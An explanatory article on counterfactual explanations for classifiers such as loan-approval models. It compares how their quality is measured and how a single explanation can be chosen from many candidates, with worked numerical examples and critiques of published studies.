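# Choosing among counterfactual explanations: how the best one depends on what the user values

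## Counterfactual explanations and the measures used to score them

A counterfactual explanation, or counterfactual, is a changed version of an input that gets a different and usually better decision from the same model. The model here is a classifier, a program trained on past cases to assign each new case to a class such as "approve" or "refuse". Each case is a list of features, such as income, age, occupation and loan amount. If a bank's model refuses an application, a counterfactual is the same application with some features changed so that the model approves it. It might be stated as "with $4,000 more income, the loan would have been approved".

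*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed using counterfactuals to explain automated decisions to the people affected without disclosing how the model works. In its example, a lender refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 a year but would have accepted them at £45,000. Such explanations are meant to help people understand a decision, contest it, or learn what to change to get a better one next time. A counterfactual that serves as advice on what to change is now called recourse.

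Wachter and colleagues defined a counterfactual explanation as the smallest change that alters the decision, but they doubted that this change is always the most useful one to know. They thought that a varied set of nearby alternatives would often be more informative, and that the right distance measure might depend on the person's capabilities. They left the choice of measure to future work, and later researchers have chosen many incompatible ones.

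One refusal has many counterfactuals because every possible application that the classifier would approve is a counterfactual for the refused applicant. *NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2022) gives an example with two features. A model refuses a loan to a 39-year-old woman who earns $32,000. A raise of $8,000 would change the decision. So would some other combinations of income and age, or waiting until she is 140, which is impossible. With twenty features, there are too many possibilities to list by hand, so an algorithm has to search for them. These algorithms, known as generation methods, search in different ways and return different answers. Stępka, Lango and Stefanowski (2024), in *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals*, ran nine of them on one person from Adult, a dataset of US census records widely used in this field. The nine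 methods returned 82 counterfactuals, and someone has to choose among them.

### Two filters and four measures

Validity and actionability work best as filters, since a candidate that fails either is of little use however well it does otherwise. A candidate is valid if it changes the model's decision, which generation methods do not always guarantee. It is actionable if it avoids changes that nobody can make, such as a change of race. Of the 82 candidates that Stępka and colleagues collected, 59 passed both filters. Five were invalid, and another 18 altered the person's race, sex or native country, with 17 altering race.

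Validity can also be scored by degree instead of as pass or fail. In *counterfactuals*, a paper on an R package, Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2023) score a candidate by how far its prediction falls short of the desired one. A graded score is useful while an algorithm is still searching, but a pass-or-fail filter is enough for choosing among finished candidates.

The remaining qualities come in degrees, and a measure is a computed score of how well a candidate does on one of them. Let $x$ be the original input, $x'$ the candidate and $p$ the number of features.

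Proximity is the distance between $x$ and $x'$. A common version adds up the changes in all features, after dividing each numerical change by the range of that feature:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_{j=1}^{p}\delta_j,\qquad \delta_j=\frac{|x_j-x'_j|}{R_j}$$

Here $R_j$ is the gap between the largest and smallest values of feature $j$ in the training data. For a feature with categories, such as occupation, $\delta_j$ is 1 if the category changes and 0 if it does not. This measure is called the range-normalised L1 distance, where L1 means a sum of absolute differences. If incomes in the data run from $20,000 to $100,000, the $8,000 raise contributes 8,000/80,000, or 0.10. Without dividing by $R_j$, one dollar of income would count as much as one year of age. Brughmans and colleagues use the sum itself. Dandl and colleagues divide it by $p$ to get the Gower distance, which always lies between 0 and 1 and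 ranks the candidates in the same order.

Sparsity is the number of features that differ, also known as the L0 distance:

$$s(x,x')=\sum_{j=1}^{p}\mathbf{1}[x_j\neq x'_j]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The usual argument for few changes is that people can handle only about five to nine pieces of information at once. Sparsity is a crude measure of effort. Brughmans and colleagues point out that a $200 raise and a $10,000 raise both count as one change.

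Plausibility is about realism, for which no direct formula exists. The usual stand-in is nearness to real cases. Let $z_1,\dots,z_k$ be the $k$ training cases nearest to the candidate. Their mean distance from it is

$$u(x')=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}d(x',z_i)$$

The 140-year-old applicant has no near neighbours, so it gets a high value. Realistic candidates get low values, so $u$ is strictly a measure of implausibility.

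Discriminative power uses the same neighbours but looks at their classes. With $b$ for the model, it is the share of neighbours that the model assigns to the same class as the candidate:

$$q(x')=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[b(z_i)=b(x')]$$

Higher scores are better. A score of 0.9 means that the model would also approve most people similar to the approved candidate, while a score of 0.2 means that it would refuse most of them.

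### One name, several formulas

Researchers use the same names for different measures, so a score can mean opposite things in two papers. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2020), which introduced the popular generation method DiCE, defines sparsity as the share of features that stay the same, so higher is better. The review *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) uses the same definition. In *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025), sparsity is the share of features that change. A sparsity of 0.9 therefore means that one feature in ten changed by DiCE's formula, but nine in ten by the other. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) counts the changed features. *ACE* (2025) lets sparsity mean either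 the number of changes or their total size, though most other authors call the total size proximity.

Proximity can be measured in even more ways. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of how researchers evaluate explanations, collects dozens of papers that measure it. According to the accompanying online catalogue from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, the options include Gower, cosine, Jaccard and Mahalanobis distances, and the choice significantly affects results. For example, the 2025 paper on actionable and diverse counterfactuals uses a cosine distance, which depends on the direction of the vector of feature values but not its length. If a counterfactual doubles every feature value, its cosine distance from the original is zero, while its L1 distance may be very large.

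The choice among ordinary distances seems to matter little, though. Brughmans and colleagues ranked ten generation methods by L1 distance and by L2 (straight-line) distance, each with two ways of scaling the features. The four sets of ranks correlated at 0.90 or more.

Plausibility is the least settled of the three. Besides the mean distance to neighbours, authors use:

- the local outlier factor, which compares how densely the training cases lie around the candidate with how densely they lie around its neighbours (*ACE* and *CounterFlowNet* (2026) both do this);
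- the error of an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild real cases and tends to do badly on unreal ones (Brughmans and colleagues);
- the agreement of two independently trained classifiers that the candidate belongs to the desired class (the "oracle score" in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*).

Brughmans and colleagues compared four plausibility formulas and found correlations from 0.45 to 0.75, so two researchers who both report "plausibility" may disagree about which method is more realistic. Definitions of "feasibility" also vary, with Stępka and colleagues defining it as the mean distance to neighbours and Mothilal and colleagues using it as an umbrella term for proximity, sparsity and limits set by the user.

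*CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks 14 generation methods on 18 datasets. It attributes the unstable rankings of methods in the literature partly to such differences in definitions and test set-ups.

### Why the measures conflict

For the refused applicant, the counterfactual with the best proximity lies just past the decision boundary, where the model switches from "refuse" to "approve", because going any further adds distance. But the model refuses many of the real people near that point, so its discriminative power is low. Realistic examples of approved applicants may also be rare there, because features are correlated. People with high incomes also tend to be older or better educated, for example, so a counterfactual that changes only one feature may match no real person. *FACE* (2019), which introduced the generation method of the same name, illustrates this with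 a drawing. Two valid counterfactuals close to the original lie in a nearly empty part of the data, while two others lie further away, among many real examples and well clear of the boundary.

Measurements by Stępka and colleagues show how strong the effect can be. On the Adult data, the generation method CADEX produced candidates at an average distance of 0.20 from the original, but only 17% of their neighbours belonged to the candidate's class. For the method FIMAP, the average distance was 2.12 and the share of neighbours in the candidate's class was 59%. The comparison is fair because both methods found counterfactuals for nearly everyone in the test.

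Closeness conflicts less consistently with plausibility. On the German Credit data, CADEX had an average distance of 1.38 and an implausibility of 3.74, against 5.05 and 1.91 for FACE. On Adult the conflict nearly disappears, as CADEX stayed much closer than FIMAP and was also slightly more realistic, with an implausibility of 0.30 against 0.35. The implausibility formula probably accounts for part of this, because it uses the nearest training cases of any class, and a candidate that differs little from a real person is still close to that person's real neighbours. Furman and colleagues instead estimate how common the candidate would be among cases of the desired class, which is a stricter test for a candidate that has only just crossed into that class.

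Brughmans and colleagues ran the largest direct test of the trade-off between sparsity and plausibility. Their method, NICE, starts with the nearest real person in the training data who gets the other decision, and copies that person's feature values into the application one at a time until the decision changes. One version skips the copying and returns the real person as the counterfactual. Another copies whichever feature shifts the prediction most at each step, which keeps the number of changes low. They compared these two versions with eight other methods on 40 datasets and two kinds of classifier, using 160,000 explanations in total. They then ranked the ten methods on each measure, with 1 as the best rank.

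With a neural network as the classifier, the sparse version had an average rank of 1.42 on sparsity and 3.86 on distance to the five nearest neighbours, while the version that returns a real person had 5.17 and 1.92. The results were similar with a random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees, where the sparse version had 1.31 and 3.90 and the version that returns a real person had 4.73 and 1.77. A version that aims at plausibility while copying features ranked between the two on both measures. Sparsity and proximity, by contrast, mostly rose and fell together, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.85, because changing few features usually means not moving far.

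The more realistic counterfactuals were also more likely to work on a different model. Brughmans and colleagues tested whether counterfactuals for the neural network would also change the random forest's decision, which matters if a bank replaces its model before an applicant returns. In the real-person version, 94.3% of them did, compared with 68.3% in the sparse version.

One case from their paper illustrates the trade-off. A divorced 52-year-old woman works 60 hours a week in sales, and the model predicts an income below $50,000. The sparse counterfactual gives her a capital gain of $5,178 and changes nothing else. The version meant to be plausible also adds two years to her age, because people with capital gains in these data tend to be older. The real person NICE started from has the same capital gain, is 54 and works 50 hours a week.

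The newer benchmark by Furman and colleagues mostly confirms the general pattern: none of the 14 methods was best on every measure. CADEX and the method of Wachter and colleagues produced the counterfactuals closest to the original, but these could fall where real cases are scarce. DiCE's were among the sparsest. Yet two methods that model the distribution of the data, PPCEF and CCHVAE, ranked next after CADEX on proximity and also did well on plausibility. A poor candidate can often be improved on both proximity and plausibility, so the choice becomes hard only among good ones. *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) still describes the trade-off between the two as the least resolved part of the field.

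Amgoud and Cooper (2026) prove in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* that some requirements on counterfactuals conflict logically, so no future method could meet them all. They set out nine axioms, formal conditions that one might want every explanation to meet, and show that seven combinations of them are contradictory. They also show that for each combination not ruled out by these seven results or by a few simple implications between the axioms, some method satisfies it.

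No method can meet all four of these conditions: it always returns an explanation, the explanation is not empty, the explanation contains only feature values that the person already has (Amgoud and Cooper's meaning of "feasibility"), and it contains only values that the person does not have. Only an empty explanation meets the last two conditions, and the second rules it out.

No method can always find new feature values that guarantee a different decision whatever the other features are. For example, a lender might refuse short loans to the self-employed and long loans to employees, and grant all others. A self-employed applicant who was refused a short loan could get approval by asking for a long one. But asking for a long loan doesn't guarantee approval, because an employee who does so is refused. Becoming an employee doesn't guarantee it either, for the same reason, and an applicant who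 made both changes would still be refused.

None of the seven results involves proximity, sparsity or plausibility. Amgoud and Cooper treat these as ways to choose among counterfactuals of one type, and they place nearly all existing methods in a single family, whose counterfactuals change the decision provided that everything else stays the same. The conflict between proximity and plausibility therefore comes from the data and the model rather than from their theorems. This is consistent with the conflict being strong on German Credit and weak on Adult.

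### Dominance, weights and a worked example

Some candidates can be ruled out without deciding which measure matters most. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Nobody who cares only about those measures has a reason to pick a dominated candidate. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the Pareto front. For the person from the Adult data, Stępka and colleagues compared the 59 remaining candidates on proximity, plausibility and discriminative power and could discard 46, leaving 13 on the front. Across their four datasets, the same step removed 83% of the candidates that had passed both filters.

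Within the front, a gain on one measure always costs something on another. The standard way to settle the matter is a weighted sum. Each person has weights on measures, numbers that state how much they care about each measure relative to the others, and the best candidate is the one with the lowest total:

$$S=w_1\cdot\text{distance}+w_2\cdot\text{number of changes}+w_3\cdot\text{implausibility},\qquad w_1+w_2+w_3=1$$

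This example compares five invented counterfactual explanations for one refused loan. All five are valid and actionable, and each measure is scored from 0 to 1, with lower scores being better.

| Candidate | Distance | Number of changes | Implausibility | Total, weights 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | Total, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.533 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.400 |
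| C | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.517 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.417 |
| E | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.583 |

D is better than E on all three measures, so nobody has reason to choose E. The other four are on the Pareto front. Someone who cares only about distance would choose A, someone who wants as few changes as possible would choose B, and someone who cares only about realism would choose C. D is not the best on any single measure, but it has the best overall score, 0.41, with weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. With equal weights, B wins narrowly, 0.40 to 0.417.

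D beats A whenever distance has less than half of the total weight. If distance and implausibility have equal weights, D beats B as long as the number of changes has a weight below 0.30. When all three measures are weighted equally, that weight is 0.33, so B narrowly beats D. A small difference in a user's preferences can therefore change which explanation is best, and so can a small error in estimating those preferences.

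The ranking also depends on the formulas used to compute the scores. Doubling all the implausibility scores, as a change of scale might do, has the same effect as doubling the weight on implausibility. With nominally equal weights, B would then fall to third place, behind C and D, which would tie for first. Saying that all three measures matter equally therefore doesn't determine a ranking until their scales are fixed.

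Scores can also be multiplied instead of added. *CounterFlowNet* does this with the weights as exponents, so a candidate that fails completely on one measure gets zero overall. If each cost $c$ in the table is turned into a score of $1-c$ and the scores are multiplied with equal weights, D wins with 0.197 against 0.18 for B, because multiplication penalizes B's poor realism more than addition does. A weighted sum can also miss some candidates on the front. If D's costs were 0.49, 0.55 and 0.50, it would still be on the front, but no set of weights could make it the winner. The average costs of A, B and C are about 0.47, 0.53 and 0.45, lower than D's on every measure, so at least one of the three always has a smaller total. The ideal point method avoids explicit weights by choosing the candidate nearest to an imaginary one with the best score on every measure.

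In practice, most people never get to state their weights. According to Stępka and colleagues, the great majority of generation methods optimise only one or two measures, usually through a weighted sum whose weights are program settings. Mothilal and colleagues balance proximity against diversity, the degree to which several counterfactuals for one person differ from each other. They tried various values on their data, settled on 0.5 and 1, and used these for all cases because they thought it problematic to give different users explanations made with different settings. But if users value different things, a uniform setting can give some of them a counterfactual they would not have chosen. In the table, equal weights would give B to the person who wanted C.

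### Weights on measures and feature costs

Preferences about counterfactuals come in two kinds, and much of the literature runs them together. Weights on measures are about the qualities of an explanation, such as whether closeness matters more than realism. Feature costs are about the person's own life: how hard it is for this applicant to earn more, borrow less or change jobs. Feature costs enter the calculation at an earlier stage, inside the distance. If $c_j$ is the cost of changing feature $j$, proximity becomes

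$$d_c(x,x')=\sum_{j=1}^{p}c_j\,\delta_j$$

Suppose one candidate raises income by $8,000, which contributes 0.10 as before, and another reduces the loan by $6,000, which contributes 0.20 because loans in the data span a range of $30,000. The raise is nearer by the plain formula. But an applicant on a fixed public salary might have a cost of 5 for income and 1 for the loan amount, which puts the raise at a distance of 0.50 and leaves the smaller loan at 0.20. A second applicant can easily take on extra shifts but needs the whole sum to buy a van. His costs are 1 for income and 4 for the loan amount, so the raise is at 0.10 and the smaller loan at 0.80. Even if both applicants judge explanations only by proximity, they choose differently because their costs give them different measures of distance.

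The plain formula gives every feature a weight of 1 after scaling. A new occupation then counts for as much as a move from the lowest income in the data to the highest, which will be right for hardly anyone. DiCE's default divides each numerical change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature varies in the population, so the scaling reflects other people rather than the user. Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that a new educational degree is hard to obtain however common degrees are in the data. They let users supply a weight for each feature, and think that an interactive tool for entering such preferences would be ideal.

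The same paper also shows how easily the two kinds of preference can be confused. Mothilal and colleagues write that a user may want to change certain features first, or may want sparser or more diverse counterfactuals, and in both cases they suggest adjusting the feature weights and a technical setting of the search. But a preference for fewer changes isn't about any particular feature. Giving income a higher weight will steer the search away from changing income, and the search may well change two other features instead.

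Actionability is the extreme case of a feature cost, where a change is so hard that nobody could make it. Other changes range widely in difficulty, and that difficulty differs from person to person. DiCE, for instance, accepts limits such as the highest income the user could reach. Stępka and colleagues note that even the list of unchangeable features could depend on the point of view of the person who writes it.

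Weights on the measures select a candidate from a Pareto front that is the same for everyone, but feature costs can change the front itself. Among the five candidates, for example, an applicant might find the changes in A unusually hard, which would raise A's distance from 0.10 to 0.55 and leave the other distances unchanged. D would then be better than A on all three measures, so A would not be chosen under any weights. Discovering this would require asking the applicant about income, working hours and the size of the loan, because questions about closeness and realism would not reveal it.

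## One compromise explanation for everyone

The weights on measures and the difficulty of changing each feature both have to come from the person affected, and lenders rarely ask about either. One response is to use a fixed rule that picks one balanced counterfactual for each applicant without asking them anything. The idea goes back to *Multi-criteria Approaches to Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2023), and Stępka and colleagues worked it out in full a year later. Stefanowski restated the case for it in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (August 2026).

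### The case for not asking

No generation method gives the best counterfactuals on every measure, so a lender can't simply use one method. On the Adult data, Stępka and colleagues found that FACE supplied about 3.5 undominated candidates per person and DiCE only 0.5, although DiCE produced twice as many candidates in total. On Compas, a dataset about criminal defendants, DiCE supplied 1.8 and FACE 0.4, mainly because nearly all of FACE's suggestions there changed features the researchers had marked as unchangeable.

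Later comparisons also suggest that no single method is best on every measure. The method in *DiCoFlex* (2025) did better than the other methods on diversity and mostly on plausibility but slightly worse on sparsity, and the paper concludes that no method optimises all the usual measures at once. In *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints*, which compares eight methods on 140 datasets, Wachter's method took opposite places in the rankings for plausibility and diversity. The 2026 benchmark by Furman and colleagues has no overall winner either.

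Algorithms that search on several measures at once can return tens or even hundreds of undominated candidates, and Stępka and colleagues argue that showing people that many would overload them. They also doubt that asking people to weight the measures would help much. Decision aids usually ask how important each criterion is, which works for criteria like price and fuel consumption. But few loan applicants have a sense of how much a discriminative power of 0.6 matters, so their stated weights could be close to noise.

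A compromise also limits how badly an explanation can suit an applicant whose weights the lender doesn't know. Among the five invented candidates for the refused loan, D may not be anyone's favourite, but its worst score on any measure is 0.45. A weighted average can't exceed the largest score that goes into it, so D's total is at most 0.45 whatever the applicant cares about. B's total could be as high as 0.60, and A's and C's as high as 0.80.

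### From 82 candidates to one

Stępka and colleagues started by running nine generation methods on the same person: Wachter's method, CEM, DiCE, FIMAP, CADEX, FACE, CFProto, ActionableRecourse and GrowingSpheres. Only DiCE is designed to return a set of counterfactuals, so the researchers found ways to get extra candidates from most of the others. They restarted GrowingSpheres and FACE with different random seeds, varied the number of features that CADEX could change, and gave FIMAP several combinations of settings. They also kept a random sample of the counterfactuals that Wachter's method and CFProto found during their searches but did not select, because these might do well on measures that the methods ignore.

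Next come the validity and actionability filters and the removal of dominated candidates. The ideal point method then picks the winner from the Pareto front. Let $g_j(x')$ be the score of candidate $x'$ on measure $j$, with lower scores better, and let $F$ be the front. The ideal point $z$, which combines the best scores found on the front, and a candidate's distance to it are

$$z_j=\min_{x'\in F} g_j(x'),\qquad D_r(x')=\Big(\sum_j \big(g_j(x')-z_j\big)^r\Big)^{1/r}$$

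The exponent $r$ sets the distance rule. With $r=1$, it is Manhattan distance, the sum of the gaps to the ideal point. With $r=2$, it is Euclidean, or straight-line, distance. As $r$ goes to infinity, it approaches Chebyshev distance, the largest gap. Stępka and colleagues rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1, then tried all three distances.

They used three measures to choose the explanation: proximity, plausibility and discriminative power. They picked these because they were only weakly correlated with one another, so each added information. They did not use sparsity, which matters to anyone who mainly wants few changes.

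The worked example is the person from the Adult data with the 82 candidates. He is 24, self-employed in a professional occupation and never married, and he works 30 hours a week. The validity filter cut the 82 candidates to 77, the actionability filter cut them to 59, and 13 of those were on the Pareto front. Of those 13, the one nearest to the ideal point by Euclidean distance changes only his capital gain, from $0 to $17,327.

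The paper's scores for this winner can't be right. The ideal point is 0.04 for proximity, 0.11 for implausibility and 1 for discriminative power, and the paper gives the winner 0.173, 0.962 and 0.11. The proximity score is correct, since $17,327 is 17.3% of the largest capital gain in the data, $99,999. But a discriminative power of 0.11 is almost as far from the ideal as a candidate can get. Exchanging the last two numbers gives the winner the best implausibility on the front and a discriminative power of 0.962, as one would expect. The preprint and the journal version by Stępka and colleagues print the same figures. In the paper's description, the man is predicted to earn more than $50,000 and the counterfactual lowers that prediction. This is probably backwards too, because a large capital gain would normally raise it.

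By the corrected scores, this is a good compromise, but it may be of no use to a 24-year-old with nothing to sell. A capital gain passes the actionability filter because the researchers fixed only race, sex and native country for Adult. The calculation doesn't account for how hard it would be for this man to make a gain of $17,327.

### Results on four datasets

Stępka and colleagues ranked the three versions of their rule, the nine separate methods and a random pick from the pooled candidates on seven measures. These were the three measures used for the choice, plus sparsity, actionability, coverage (the share of people for whom a method finds any counterfactual) and instability (how far apart the counterfactuals of two very similar people are). Fico, the fourth dataset, is about credit applicants.

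The average ranks printed in the paper don't match its scores. On German Credit, for example, GrowingSpheres comes twelfth of thirteen on both proximity and plausibility. Even if it came first on the other five measures, its average rank would be 4.14, but the paper gives 2.71. The table shows each average rank as printed, followed by the one calculated from the printed scores, with tied methods given the average of their places. Lower ranks are better.

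| Choice of counterfactual | German | Adult | Compas | Fico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal point, Manhattan | 1.86 / 3.86 | 1.86 / 3.50 | 2.00 / 3.86 | 2.57 / 3.71 |
| Ideal point, Euclidean | 2.00 / 4.00 | 2.00 / 3.50 | 2.14 / 4.71 | 2.14 / 4.07 |
| Ideal point, Chebyshev | 2.14 / 4.07 | 2.14 / 3.71 | 2.29 / 5.07 | 2.14 / 4.36 |
| Best single method | 2.71 / 5.79 | 3.00 / 5.21 | 3.00 / 6.07 | 2.71 / 5.79 |
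| Random selection | 6.86 / 8.07 | 3.86 / 8.00 | 3.86 / 8.71 | 3.86 / 7.36 |

The main finding still holds after the correction, with all three versions of the rule beating every individual method on all four datasets. The best individual method in the corrected ranks differs by dataset, so a lender who settled on one would have had to guess which. DiCE ranks best on German Credit, CEM on Compas, CADEX on Fico, and a row labelled ActionableRecourse on Adult. The figures in that row probably belong to FACE, because elsewhere in the paper ActionableRecourse finds a valid counterfactual for only about one person in ten on Adult.

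Still, the comparison somewhat favours the rule. The filters guarantee a perfect score for actionability, and with nine methods to draw on, the rule always had a candidate left to choose, so its coverage was perfect too. It also minimises three more of the seven measures. Only sparsity and instability are independent tests, and its results on sparsity are mediocre. The Manhattan version changes an average of 7.3 features on Fico and 6.1 on German Credit, while DiCE changes 1.9 on both. An applicant who wants only one or two things to work on would be better off with DiCE.

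The random baseline helps separate the effect of the selection rule from the effect of having a large pool of candidates. Random selection never did better than any version of the rule on any measure, but it seems to have skipped the actionability filter, since only 88% of its picks on Adult and 70% on Compas were actionable. A random pick from the Pareto front is a stronger baseline, and Stępka and colleagues report that the ideal point gives significantly better average scores than this too. This is some reassurance that the calculation works, but a rule that selects for low scores should be expected to beat random selection on those scores.

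In a simulation over 136 possible weightings, the rule also did well for most users without a strong leaning towards one measure.

### The preference inside the distance rule

Stępka and colleagues call the ideal point a "no preference" approach because it needs no weights from the user. The five loan candidates show why that is only half true. Their ideal point is (0.10, 0.10, 0.05), which combines A's distance, B's number of changes and C's implausibility. These are the distances to it:

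| Candidate | Manhattan | Euclidean | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.35 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| C | 1.30 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| D | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| E | 1.50 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

B wins by Manhattan distance, and D wins by the other two. Manhattan distance adds up the raw scores and subtracts a constant, so it always agrees with a weighted sum with equal weights, as Stępka and colleagues themselves point out. Equal weights express a preference that someone who cares mostly about realism doesn't share.

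A higher exponent gives large gaps more weight relative to small ones. B matches the ideal on number of changes but is 0.55 away from it on implausibility, while D is at most 0.35 away on any criterion. The choice switches from B to D at an exponent of about 1.14, so a slight increase in the weight on large gaps is enough to change the outcome.

The two extremes, Manhattan and Chebyshev distance, suit different aims when the lender knows nothing about an applicant's weights. If every set of weights is equally likely, the candidate closest to the ideal point by Manhattan distance has the lowest expected total. If the lender would rather limit the damage from a wrong guess, Chebyshev distance is the right rule, because a candidate's largest gap to the ideal point equals the most that any applicant could lose by getting it instead of their own favourite. That maximum is 0.35 for D and 0.55 for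 B, where the applicant who loses most cares only about realism and would have chosen C. The choice of distance rule therefore reflects the lender's attitude to risk, although the applicant bears the consequences.

On the benchmark data, the three rules gave similar averages. On Adult, for instance, the mean distance from the original was 1.02, 0.99 and 0.96, and the mean discriminative power was 0.94, 0.93 and 0.89. Stępka and colleagues note that the Euclidean and Chebyshev versions still select different candidates than the Manhattan version does, so the counterfactual a person gets can depend on the rule.

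The rules disagree more sharply if D gets slightly worse and moves to (0.50, 0.50, 0.48). D is then one of those candidates on the Pareto front that no weighted sum can select. For D to beat both A and C, the weight on implausibility would have to be less than about 1.6 times the weight on number of changes, but for D to beat B, it would have to be more than 3.3 times.

The new D is still closest by Chebyshev distance, though, with a largest gap of 0.43, compared with 0.50 for E and 0.55 for B. By Euclidean distance, B is now closer than D (0.68 against 0.71). Choosing D would therefore give every applicant who judges by a weighted sum a counterfactual that is worse, by their own standards, than some other one on the list. D remains a sensible choice when the weights are unknown, but the reason for choosing it disappears once the applicant can state even rough weights.

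Removing dominated candidates, by contrast, makes no difference to the final choice, as Stępka and colleagues found when they left the step out. If D dominates E, then D is at least as near to the ideal point as E on every measure, so E can't be nearer overall. Removing dominated candidates doesn't move the ideal point either, because some undominated candidate always has the best score on each measure. The step still shortens the list for anyone who wants to read it, and other selection rules may need it.

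This only holds if the scales of the measures stay fixed. Suppose a sixth candidate, F, has scores of 0.60, 1.00 and 0.60. D dominates F, so F should not affect the choice. But if the lender rescales each measure so that the worst candidate on the list gets 1 and the best gets 0, F stretches the scale for number of changes and shrinks B's advantage on that measure. With F on the list, D wins by Manhattan distance, 1.35 to 1.42. If the lender removes F before rescaling, B wins, 1.42 to 1.46. Stępka and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the scales from the whole dataset.

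### TOPSIS and a smart-home system

A close relative of the ideal point method is TOPSIS, the Technique for Order of Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution. It adds a second imaginary candidate with the worst score on every measure, and ranks the real ones by

$$C=\frac{d^-}{d^-+d^+}$$

where $d^+$ is the Euclidean distance to the ideal point and $d^-$ the distance to the worst point. The highest value wins. Stępka and colleagues tried a different rule that also uses both points, and in preliminary experiments it did slightly better than the equally weighted sum. For another type of explanation, which scores how much each feature contributed to a decision, *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) found TOPSIS and the weighted sum to be the best ways of combining several explanations into one.

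Applied to the original five candidates with equal weights, TOPSIS ranks B first with 0.53, ahead of D with 0.51, even though D is nearer to the ideal point. B leads because it is so far from the worst point on number of changes. Textbook TOPSIS, however, first divides each column of scores by the square root of the sum of its squares, after which D wins, 0.51 to 0.50.

TOPSIS is also known for rank reversal, in which adding a new option changes the order of the old ones. Shyur and Shih (2024) analysed mathematically how this depends on the scaling and on which of the same three distances is used, especially when the new option is a strong one. A lender that adds a tenth method for generating counterfactuals might therefore start giving some applicants a different explanation from among the old candidates, even though their circumstances haven't changed.

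Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, built TOPSIS into a system that explains the behaviour of smart homes. The homes run on rules such as "if it is after 5 p.m., turn on the lamp", and the system tells residents what would have had to be different for a device to do what they expected. It first drops changes that nobody can make, such as to the weather, along with any explanation that needs more than three changes. TOPSIS then ranks the rest on four measures:

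- the number of changes;
- how recently the state in question last occurred, since people find it more natural to undo recent events;
- how many knock-on effects the changes would have on other devices;
- how unusual the states involved are.

In the paper's example, Alice walks into the living room, wants it dark and finds the lamp on. The possible explanations involve the sun not having set, sunny weather, an earlier time of day, or an empty room. A person can bring about only the last, so the system tells her that the lamp would have been off if the room had been empty. The controllability filter left only this candidate, so TOPSIS had nothing to rank. The explanation is true but doesn't help Alice much, because she wants to be in the dark room.

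Trapp and colleagues also ran a study with 17 people, but it didn't test the ranking, because participants compared the counterfactuals with causal explanations ("the speaker is on because...") and not with counterfactuals chosen in another way. Participants preferred neither type overall. They tended to prefer the causal explanation under time pressure and the counterfactual when they wanted to change something. The researchers concluded that a system should adapt the type of explanation to the user's situation and goals, which fits poorly with choosing the counterfactual itself by one formula for everybody.

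### Do people like compromises?

Stępka and colleagues cite two user studies as evidence that people want balanced counterfactuals. One of them, *Evaluating the Practicality of Counterfactual Explanations* (Spreitzer, Haned and van der Linden, 2022), compared CARE with Wachter's method, which looks only for the nearest counterfactual. CARE looks for counterfactuals that resemble real cases and connect to them, changes related features together, and respects limits on what can change.

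The 135 participants read about Charlie, a fictional person who a model had predicted would either earn less than $50,000 (69 participants, using the Adult data) or fail a school course (66 participants). They saw CARE's suggestions and answered questions about them, then did the same for Wachter's method. Of the 135, 113 said they preferred CARE. Participants also found its suggestions less surprising, clearer, more realistic and more sensible than Wachter's, and all these differences were statistically significant.

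But the two methods differed in more than the number of aims. Participants saw five suggestions from CARE, always shown first, and only one from Wachter's method. Spreitzer and colleagues also gave only CARE the rules that race and gender can't change and that age can't decrease. Without those rules, Wachter's method often advised the failing student to be younger. Such advice would make any method look impractical, and a simple actionability filter would have removed it.

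The results for the two datasets support this reading. On the school data, CARE did significantly better on every rating question. On Adult, Wachter's method often suggested being older, which happens without any effort. There, the difference was significant on only two questions: whether the number of suggestions was right and whether they were varied enough. Five suggestions have an obvious advantage over one on both. Realism ratings tended slightly to favour Wachter's method.

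So the study is good evidence that people dislike impossible advice, and it suggests that they find one suggestion too few. It offers little evidence about compromise, because CARE's five suggestions were never reduced to a single balanced one, and participants who thought five were better than one give little support to a procedure that ends with one. A direct test would show people the candidate nearest to the ideal point alongside the closest, the sparsest and the most realistic from the same filtered set. More basically, a good average score may not mean much to people, since *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* found in 2026 that the measures track human ratings only weakly.

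In 2024, Stępka and colleagues left it to future research whether people trade the measures off against each other or care about just one. Two years later, Stefanowski wrote that the framework "aligns with the human perspective", but offered no new study of counterfactuals to support this. The human study in his paper tested a different kind of explanation, which highlights the areas of a photograph that led a model to recognise an animal. Its 148 respondents gave the most points overall to a method called ProtoPNet, but for bison they gave the most to another method, ACE. Respondents who had used explanation methods before leaned towards ProtoPNet, while those new to them preferred ACE.

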